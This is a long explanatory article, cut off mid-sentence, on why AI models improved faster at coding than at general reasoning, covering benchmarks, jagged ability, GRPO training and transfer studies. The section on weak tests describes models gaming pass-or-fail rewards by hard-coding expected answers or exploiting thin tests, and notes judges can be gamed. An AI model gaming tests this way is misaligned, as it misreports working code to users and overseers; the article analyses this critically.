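# How far skill at writing code is from general human reasoning in current AI models

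## Code generation, broad reasoning and uneven ability

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. They now write a large share of professional software, but researchers disagree about how much other reasoning ability comes with that skill. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, contrasted two of the company's products. He said the free voice assistant in ChatGPT would "fumble the dumbest questions" from somebody's Instagram feed, while Codex, the paid coding system, could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base, or find and exploit security holes. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his conclusion that people who have only tried the free product and people who use the newest models for programming,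 mathematics and research are talking past each other.

Part of this contrast came from comparing an old model with a newer one. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the voice assistant gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and ran on a GPT-4o-era model, far weaker than the one behind Codex. OpenAI has since replaced that voice model. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 8 July, describes a new one that passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background, so Karpathy's comparison no longer holds in its original form.

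Age may not explain everything, though. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several leading chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away to get his car repaired. They told him to walk. Metz does not name the versions, so it is unclear whether programmers were getting good work from the same models.

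### From predicting text to working as an agent

Developers first pretrain a language model on large amounts of text, including web pages, books, transcripts and computer programs. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one step of this process. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate training program then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in the network, to make the actual next word more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. Pretraining rewards output that resembles the text, and such output is often but not always correct.

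Further training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. Human workers pick the best of several responses, and training adjusts the model to fit their choices. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. In mathematics and programming, a computer can judge the results by checking whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Researchers call this automatic signal a verifiable reward, and Karpathy thinks it explains much of code's lead over other skills. In a passage from his review of 2025, reproduced in Willison (2025), he adds that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how.

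The text of those calculations is the chain of thought. It helps because a model reads its own output as it writes. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two results.

A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it takes an action, sees the result and continues. The software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop. When a coding model writes a command to run a program's tests, the harness executes the command and returns any error message. The model then writes a correction, and the cycle repeats. The harness also selects what the model still sees once the record of the work is too long for it to read in full. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses.

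So Karpathy's two products differed in their tools as well as their age. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that includes its tools, and notes that tools could substantially change the performance of both models and people. A model's result with a good harness is weak evidence of how the same model would perform without one, and vice versa.

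### Three levels of coding task

"Writing code" covers tasks that vary widely in breadth. The narrowest is writing one function, a short, self-contained piece of a program with a stated input and output, such as one that takes a list of dates and returns the earliest. The request contains everything the model needs, and a few tests are enough to show whether the function works.

Repairing a repository, the full set of files that make up a piece of software, is more demanding. Suppose a user reports that invoices show the wrong date for customers in Japan. The cause could be anywhere in thousands of files, and the fix must not break anything else that depends on the same code. Tests can still check much of the repair, if someone has written them.

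The broadest job is delivering a product to people whose wishes are unclear. For example, a clinic wants "a better booking system". The receptionists and the doctors want different things from it, people discover some of their wishes only when they see a first version, and no test written beforehand can establish that the finished system is what the clinic needed.

Observers in April 2026 disagreed about how far up this scale the models had come. Karpathy credited them with restructuring whole code bases on their own. Metz wrote that Claude and Codex produced code quickly but were not that good at understanding how each piece fits into a larger application, and needed human help with that. Neither offered a measurement. The two views may be closer than they look, because restructuring is a favourable case. A restructured program should do what it did before, so its old behaviour provides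 a standard to check it against, which is missing when a new piece is added to an application that is still taking shape.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

Broad reasoning means handling unfamiliar problems in many domains, with incomplete instructions, while learning along the way. Writing one function requires very little of this, while delivering a product requires nearly all of it. We therefore learn little from the claim that a model can code unless we know which task is meant.

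The learning part of the definition separates having a skill from being able to acquire one. Two people who translate Portuguese equally well would get the same mark on a Portuguese test, even if one grew up with the language and the other learned it in six months. To compare how well they learn, an examiner would need to test them on a language new to both and record how long each spent studying it. François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, told Metz that AI has many different skills but lacks general intelligence.

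The distinction is pressing for language models because they are trained on so much text. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that exams for people rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A bar exam mark predicts something about a human law graduate partly because no graduate could pass by recall on that scale, so the same mark from a model may predict less, or something different.

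### How researchers test models

Most evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test items meant to measure a particular ability. GSM-8K, for instance, contains more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

Judging whether a score is high requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group can decide the result. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than 2025, on skills such as judging the limits of their own knowledge and reading social situations. It also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people, twelve in each of three groups. Engineers averaged 66.7, doctoral students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8, four points above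 the school students but only a tenth of a point above the engineers. Saying that it "surpasses humans" would be accurate but would tell a reader almost nothing. The median model scored 57.9, below all three groups.

Test conditions also affect results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials, while models get only the question. It also borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A child can fail a test because she misunderstands the wording, and a model can fail because it does not answer in the required format. A single failure or success is therefore weak evidence of whether an ability is present.

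Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The usual protection is a held-out test, whose items are kept private. For example, a test maker might write 500 problems, publish 400 and keep 100 private. If the two sets are equally hard and a model solves 90% of the published problems but 60% of the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

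Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. If three systems score 97%, 98% and 98%, the difference may come down to one faulty answer key. Human scores can saturate too, as when Li and colleagues' pilot participants hit the 100% ceiling on two of the abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index so that it can compare models over longer periods than any single test stays useful.

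### Jaggedness

AI models do far better than most people on some tasks and worse on others that seem no harder, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to a mailing list on the history of words, traces "jagged intelligence" to Karpathy in 2024, and before that to a 2023 paper on a "jagged technological frontier". That paper was based on a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the errors are local and hard to predict. A model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one, and a small change in phrasing or formatting may change whether the answer is right.

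But people are uneven too. *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*, from the investor's newsletter MBI Deep Dives, cites Isaac Newton, who wrote more about alchemy and biblical chronology than about physics and mathematics combined. It suggests that humans may be just as jagged as machines and merely better at avoiding subjects that would expose their weaknesses. Newton is a weak example of this, because his alchemy shows that a great physicist could spend years on a hopeless project, which is different from failing at things a ten-year-old can do. Karpathy, whom the newsletter quotes, grants that people have some jaggedness but finds their abilities far more "coupled". He said that talking to a model felt like talking to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at once.

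Morris and colleagues build this objection into their definition. They call a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern, so a model with the same pattern as people would be smooth. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation (z = (x − μ)/σ), capping extreme values at a limit such as 3. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, or 1.99 deviations above the average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 deviations below. The example is little more than an illustration of the method, since it covers two tasks and compares the model with experts on one and ordinary people on the other.

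Even a large spread in such scores would be a difference of degree. A model's unevenness would differ in kind from a person's if success at one task no longer told an observer what to expect on others. A person who can reorganise a large program can be relied on to see that a car has to be taken to the repair shop to be fixed, and employers and examiners routinely depend on such inferences. Coey worries in *On Jaggedness* that AI might be uneven in an alien way that human institutions are not built to handle. People can usually close a gap in their ability after someone points it out, and the difference would be deeper still if a model could not.

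People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this g, for general intelligence. Benchmark scores across AI models are also related, so Mitchell's claim that skills in AI do not predict one another in this way is wrong about those scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One pairing in the first paper does fit Mitchell's claim, because scores for writing code and for hard general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. However, the analysis included pairings with as few as five models, so this result could be noise.

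These high correlations need careful interpretation. Epoch AI cautions that general ability rises with a model's release date and training compute, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations almost regardless of the tests. A correlation among models also doesn't compare them with people. Every model could be excellent at code and poor at tracking hidden objects, and the correlation would still be perfect if the better coders were also slightly better at tracking. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this pattern. The systems it profiled differed in overall level, but language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities and planning and object permanence among the weakest, in much the same order across systems. Mitchell's point still holds if it is read as a claim about the strengths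 and weaknesses these systems share.

This uneven pattern of ability may not last. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others listed in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. In the two-task example of Morris and colleagues, the score on the visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75% with the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. That model beat the human average on the puzzles and had a smaller gap between its two scores. Morris and colleagues still expect jaggedness to endure, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might one day direct its own learning well enough to remove its relative weaknesses.

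## Why code improved faster than most other skills

Models improved quickly at writing code in large part because a computer can check the code, so developers can train them with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) without paying anyone to read the programs. Programming has other advantages too, and researchers disagree about how much each one contributed.

### From test results to new weights

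A common form of RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each programming problem, the model first writes several programs, say eight. The training software runs all eight against the problem's tests and gives a reward of 1 to each program that passes and 0 to each that fails. It then works out how each program did relative to the group. Researchers call this number the advantage:

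advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the last step, the software changes the model's weights so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and programs with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage causes a larger change, up to a cap that keeps any single update small.

Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. So the update raises the probability of each passing program more strongly than it lowers the probability of each failing one. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation this way, dividing by the number of attempts. *OR Else* (2026) points out that this choice affects the result. Dividing by seven instead would give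 advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

Rare results count for more. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, and if only one fails, its advantage is −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets right or wrong on almost every attempt.

But if all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves a dead zone around the hardest problems, which are the ones a developer would most like the model to learn. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight times about 92% of the time. RLVR therefore works best on problems that the model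 can already solve sometimes.

### The other advantages of code

Much of a coding model's skill may come from pretraining. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that code suits pretraining even better than it suits reinforcement learning. A model that learns from an existing program gets a correction at every word. A failed test gives only one bit of information about the whole program and doesn't show where the fault lies. Basic GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then lowers the probability of every line, including the correct ones.

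Zhao names three properties that make existing code so informative. First, its syntax is strict, so a computer can immediately detect an invalid program, such as one with a missing bracket. Second, a compiler (the software that translates a program into a form the machine can run) can often report which line contains an error. Third, the parts of a program mostly keep their meaning wherever they appear. A sorting function gives the same output in a web server and in a data pipeline, so what a model learns from one project remains useful in another.

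The public supply of code is also enormous, but Zhao doubts that volume explains the lead. Models have even more ordinary prose to learn from, and game-playing systems can generate unlimited practice, yet neither has brought such steady progress. The comparison with prose is imperfect, because the models that write code well were also trained on prose. Zhao argues more persuasively that so much good code exists partly because people can easily check and filter it.

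From this Zhao builds a hierarchy of five levels, which ranks tasks by the feedback available to a learner.

| Level | Feedback | Example | Expected result of scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, because rival hypotheses produce identical observations | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop | No progress |
| 1 | Adversarial, because the target shifts as the learner adapts | Ranking pages whose owners game the ranking | Unstable |
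| 2 | Noisy | Detecting spam | Depends on the amount of data |
| 3 | Indirect, because errors eventually show but nothing confirms success | Testing a program | Steady but unconfirmed progress |
| 4 | Direct, with an immediate verdict on every output | Compiling a program, checking a formal proof | Predictable progress |

If the hierarchy is right, tasks on higher levels should improve more predictably as models grow, given the same model design and amount of data. Zhao accepts that a systematic violation would count against the theory but does not test the prediction. Code's position in the hierarchy is also unclear, because Zhao puts program testing at level 3 but counts test suites among the level 4 checkers when discussing code generation. Level 3 seems the better place, because a test can show that a program is wrong but cannot prove that it is correct.

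DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series seem to contradict Zhao's contrast between the two methods, because they became much better at code and mathematics through reinforcement learning, the supposedly inferior one. Zhao answers that these systems all started from strong pretrained models and were trained with rewards from reliable checkers. This is a fair reply, but Zhao gives up much of the original contrast in making it, and ends by treating whether a checker is available as more important than which method is used.

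Zhao also concludes that success at code does not show that language models reason in any general sense. On this view, the model captures statistical regularities, and the compiler or test suite checks whether the result is correct. Some of this caution is justified, because if code is an unusually favourable case, success at it is weak evidence about skills that lack its advantages. But those advantages only explain why training worked, and the model may still have learned to reason more generally.

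### Karpathy's thesis and the case of mathematics

Karpathy had made a broader claim in *Verifiability* on 16 November 2025 (dated by Willison, 2025). He argued that neural networks automate tasks that people can verify, whereas traditional software automates tasks that people can specify as exact instructions, such as bookkeeping. He wrote that a model can practise a task if it can start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and be rewarded automatically for each one. He expected models to improve rapidly at tasks that meet these conditions, possibly surpassing the best experts, and to lag at creative or strategic work and tasks that need common sense.

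Mathematics is a good test because computers can check the answers to many problems, but few problems have the rest of code's infrastructure. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. In September 2026, after Epoch AI had corrected the problem set, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

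Faulty answers and OpenAI's access to solutions complicate the comparison. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58%, so faulty answers cannot explain a score of 5%. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, which included five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs. Astra's score is so close to perfect that leaked solutions can explain little of it, provided that the corrected set still contains most of the withheld problems.

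The result fits Karpathy's thesis, and most of the rise came after he published it. It does not isolate the cause, because developers also improved pretraining and spent more on computing over the same period. It is evidence against Zhao's claim that language models cannot prove theorems because they only approximate statistical patterns. Producing a checkable answer is different from writing a proof, but OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Zhao's hierarchy predicted steady progress on formal proofs, and that prediction has been more accurate than the claim.

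Checkable answers alone are not enough to make a skill improve quickly. In noze's tables, Astra nearly completed Tier 4 but came last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose questions also have definite answers. Last place among strong models need not mean a poor score, but the result shows that a lead on one checkable test does not guarantee a lead on another. Practice may help less when a question depends on a fact the model never learned.

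A summary of a 2026 interview with Karpathy, reposted by MarketNews, adds a second factor, which is how much attention developers give a task in training. This makes the thesis more realistic but harder to refute, because a defender of the thesis can explain any checkable task that lags by saying that nobody trained for it. A fair test would need to compare tasks on which developers had spent similar effort.

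### Weak tests and tasks without a checker

A program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. For example, a function might be meant to return the earliest date in a list. If every test uses a list already in order, a program that returns the first item will pass, and GRPO will give it the same advantage as a correct program. Another program could store the expected answers and look them up. Zhao regards this kind of hard-coding as an easy way to game a pass-or-fail reward, and more training on the same tests would make it more common.

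Better tests reduce the problem, but no finite set of tests removes it, since two programs can agree on every test and differ on the next input. This weakness distorts both training and some software benchmarks. A measurable target can also be far from a good one. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable goal is the time people spend watching videos, which a system can become excellent at increasing without making anyone glad they watched.

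Other tasks, such as the clinic's booking system, have no adequate test to strengthen. The Decoder reports that progress has been slower in fields such as writing and consulting for this reason. It adds that OpenAI was rumoured in the summer of 2025 to have a "universal verifier" that would extend reinforcement learning to every field, but that nothing concrete had come of it by April 2026.

### Rubrics and model judges as rewards

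Researchers have tried to replace the missing checker with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model usually judges which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives five points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, three for asking about other medicines and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns seven of the ten points, or a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that RLVR is a special case of this scheme, with one criterion that a computer can check exactly.

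The rest of the training can stay the same. The model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Partial credit has an advantage over pass-or-fail tests, because a group of poor answers will seldom all receive the same score, and the model can learn from the differences.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes an experiment that combined exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both kinds of reward worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, other researchers wrote rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss. For open-ended questions, a method called QuRL writes a rubric for each question from material on the web and uses it as the reward in GRPO.

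These results are stronger evidence for adding rubrics to exact checks than for replacing exact checks with rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers also use rubrics to evaluate open-ended writing and professional reasoning. A model trained on rubric scores may earn higher ones because it improved at the task, or only because it learned what that kind of judge rewards. Zhao recommends keeping the checker separate from the learner. A compiler is fully separate because it shares no weights with the model, but a judge that is itself a language model may miss the same errors as the model it grades.

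### New ability or better reliability

GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in one run and 17% when success in either of two runs counted. Researchers call these scores pass@1 and pass@2, where pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92% when p is 0.01 and 2.5% when p is 0.0001.

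The measure is central to a dispute about what RLVR does. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the originals overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but also leaves it unable to find some that it could find before.

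The researchers found the same pattern on programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. In mathematics a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so they read the solutions to 25 elementary problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Their claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the originals rests partly on a comparison of text probabilities on only two problems, which is weaker evidence.

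Several replies found that RLVR can expand what a model is able to solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow a model's range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and widens it. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested an image-reading model on mazes with two turns. The original model solved none of them even with 512 attempts, and the trained one solved about 10%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but this didn't show in the average because the model became unable to solve others.

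*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model could gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

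The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a partly pretrained model, which had not yet studied worked solutions to the same questions, and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the loss that Yue and colleagues described. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When they first gave the model a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original model's. This is consistent with another finding by Yue and colleagues, that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by training on a stronger model's solutions.

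*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), the most careful re-examination, retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover (an early lead followed by a later loss), and only narrowly. The length limit mattered a great deal because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. In one comparison at a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the original model ran out of room on 30.6% of its answers and the trained model on 12.2%, so a tight limit makes the trained model look better. On two sets of programming problems, Yang found gains at pass@1 and no supported crossover.

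These negative results are weaker than they first appear. Yang calculates that one of the comparisons had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size estimated. On 1,060 new mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their originals by about two points at 128 attempts. One of these, ProRL, had been trained for unusually long, so prolonged training does not always prevent the loss. The evidence did not support a loss in two models with seven billion weights. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of one small model with GRPO, and all four fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

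Yang also found that the loss comes from a small share of problems. Before ProRL's training, the model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. RLVR made the model more reliable on most hard problems, but on 2 to 3% of those the original could solve, the trained model repeated the same wrong answer almost every time. This result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors, which adds support for the sceptics.

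Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and the largest commercial training runs could behave differently. The dispute also matters less in practice for programming than for other skills. A programmer with good tests can have a model make 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so even a rare success is usable, whereas a lawyer would have to read through 256 drafts of a contract to find a good one.

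## How far training on code and mathematics carries over

Training on code and mathematics improves some of a model's other reasoning. The size of the effect depends on the skill, the model and the training method, and part of it has little to do with code or mathematics. Researchers use the term "transfer" for an improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. They measure it by training matched models that differ only in whether their training data included the code or mathematics, then testing them on other tasks.

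### Matched models

A fair test of training on code compares models trained on the same total amount of text. If one model trains on 100 billion tokens of prose and another on the same prose plus 25 billion tokens of code, the second may do better simply because it had more data. Researchers therefore usually replace some of the prose with code. In this example, the second model would train on 75 billion tokens of prose and 25 billion of code. The comparison shows whether the code helped more than the prose it replaced, which is a stricter test than whether the code helped at all.

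Comparing commercial models cannot settle how far training on code and mathematics carries over, because companies change many things at once between models, including size, data and reinforcement learning, and rarely publish the details. If a new model is better at both programming and legal questions, it may just have been trained on more legal text. Correlations between such models' test scores have the same weakness.

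### Code in pretraining

For *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained 64 small models, with 470 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their best recipe started with equal parts code and text and continued with mostly text. A model trained this way scored 8.2% higher than a text-only model on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% higher on factual knowledge. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% gain would turn a score of 50 into 54.1.

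The study that made the case for training on code also found losses when code replaced text. In models trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens, a mix with 25% code raised reasoning performance by 3.4%, but training on code alone lowered it by 18.3%. Factual knowledge fell by 3.4% with 25% code and by 31% with 75% code.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a much less favourable conclusion by defining code more narrowly. They counted only executable programs, stripped of comments and explanations. Both of their models were also trained on material that mixes code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Adding pure code greatly improved programming, but the average mathematics score was 14.38% lower than when other text took its place. Scores on elementary word problems barely changed, and most of the loss was on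 harder problems.

The two results are compatible if much of the improvement in reasoning comes from the mixed material. Aryabumi and colleagues' data partly support this. When they replaced 15% of code-only training data with material such as programmers' discussions and notebooks, performance on reasoning in ordinary language rose by 6.3%, even though programming scores fell. But their most effective addition was a small amount of high-quality synthetic code, which raised reasoning performance by 9%. This code consisted of formally verified programming problems, so it is hard to say whether the programs or the problem descriptions helped.

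The loss in mathematics was also much smaller than 14.38% in the four other models Zhao and colleagues trained, which varied in size and design. Averaging the individual mathematics scores they list gives losses of about 3 to 6%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the main model did 47% worse when trained on code, but all four of the others did better. The experiments give good reason to doubt that pure code improves reasoning in general, but weaker reason to think it seriously harms mathematical performance.

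To find text that does help, Zhao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise the layout of code. They used it to pick out mathematical texts with a similar structure, such as solutions divided into subgoals, cases and checks. Replacing ordinary mathematical text with these raised the average mathematics score by 17.56% and lowered the programming score by about 1%. The selected texts were also more than five times as long as the originals, so the gain could come as much from fuller explanations as from structure.

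### Reinforcement learning and imitation

After pretraining, a developer can teach a model mathematics by reinforcement learning or by imitation, which trains it to reproduce another model's worked solutions word by word. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using the same mathematical questions. They started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base and took the solutions for imitation from a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers.

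| Test (score in %) | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics and improved its science and planning. But imitation made it worse at programming and following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved its programming and preserved its ability to follow instructions. The planning scores need some caution, because a jump from 11% to over 65% after training only on mathematics suggests that the original model was failing for a simpler reason than poor planning, such as not giving its answer in the expected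 form.

Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how far each method moved the model from its original behaviour. They asked the trained models to write an email resigning from a job, and counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words used in deliberation, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a proof but out of place in a short email. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces, so it tends to change the model's other behaviour less.

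Later experiments weakened the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from imitation after short training but not after longer training, and concluded that the data and the strength of the original model also matter. Reinforcement learning can lower scores outside the subject trained on, too. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of it on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 1.74 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 0.31, and the gap widened with further training.

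*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a Qwen3 model and Gemma-3, an open model from Google, received identical mathematical training, one improved and the other got worse on many tasks outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues' controlled result may therefore be partly specific to Qwen3, and a result from any single model family is weak evidence about language models in general. The paper also found that adding code to the Qwen3 model's training improved its programming but not everything else.

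### Which skills gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested which domains benefit from training on others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time, using Guru, a collection of problems they built. The models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another domain, but improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" unless trained on examples from those domains.

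In the simulation tasks, the model reads a piece of code and predicts its output, or works out the input, without running it. Training on programming problems did little to improve performance on these tasks, even though they seem very close to writing code. A person who learned to write programs would normally get better at tracing them too.

Scores on easier mathematics and code tests also rose readily with training on other domains, while scores on the hardest tests rose much less. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only the harder mathematics problems instead of the unfiltered set, its score on the AIME competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Choosing data to maximise a mathematics score can therefore make the training less helpful in other domains.

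The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning brings out abilities from pretraining, which includes plenty of mathematics, code and science, while the model has to learn rarer skills from examples. They inferred this from the pattern of results and did not test it by varying the pretraining data. The most striking comparison was on zebra puzzles, which involve working out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Guru's 7-billion-weight model, which had been trained on them, scored 39.4%, while models of the same size that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so scores that close to zero probably mean that those models often failed to give a usable answer, and the gap may exaggerate the difference in logical ability.

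The pattern has held up in at least one newer model. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four domains it trained on, while its logic and puzzle performance improved mainly with training on the same kind of task. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which used mathematically guaranteed limits on performance instead of measured scores, found that training on mathematics helped every other domain but training on other domains did little for mathematics. Training on database queries lowered the guaranteed limit for mathematics by 4 points. How much training on other domains improves mathematics may depend on how much mathematics the model can already do.

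### Gains that do not come from the subject

In the most important of the 2026 experiments, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues added a control that the earlier ones lacked. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, checking its final answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, scoring its replies with a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer).

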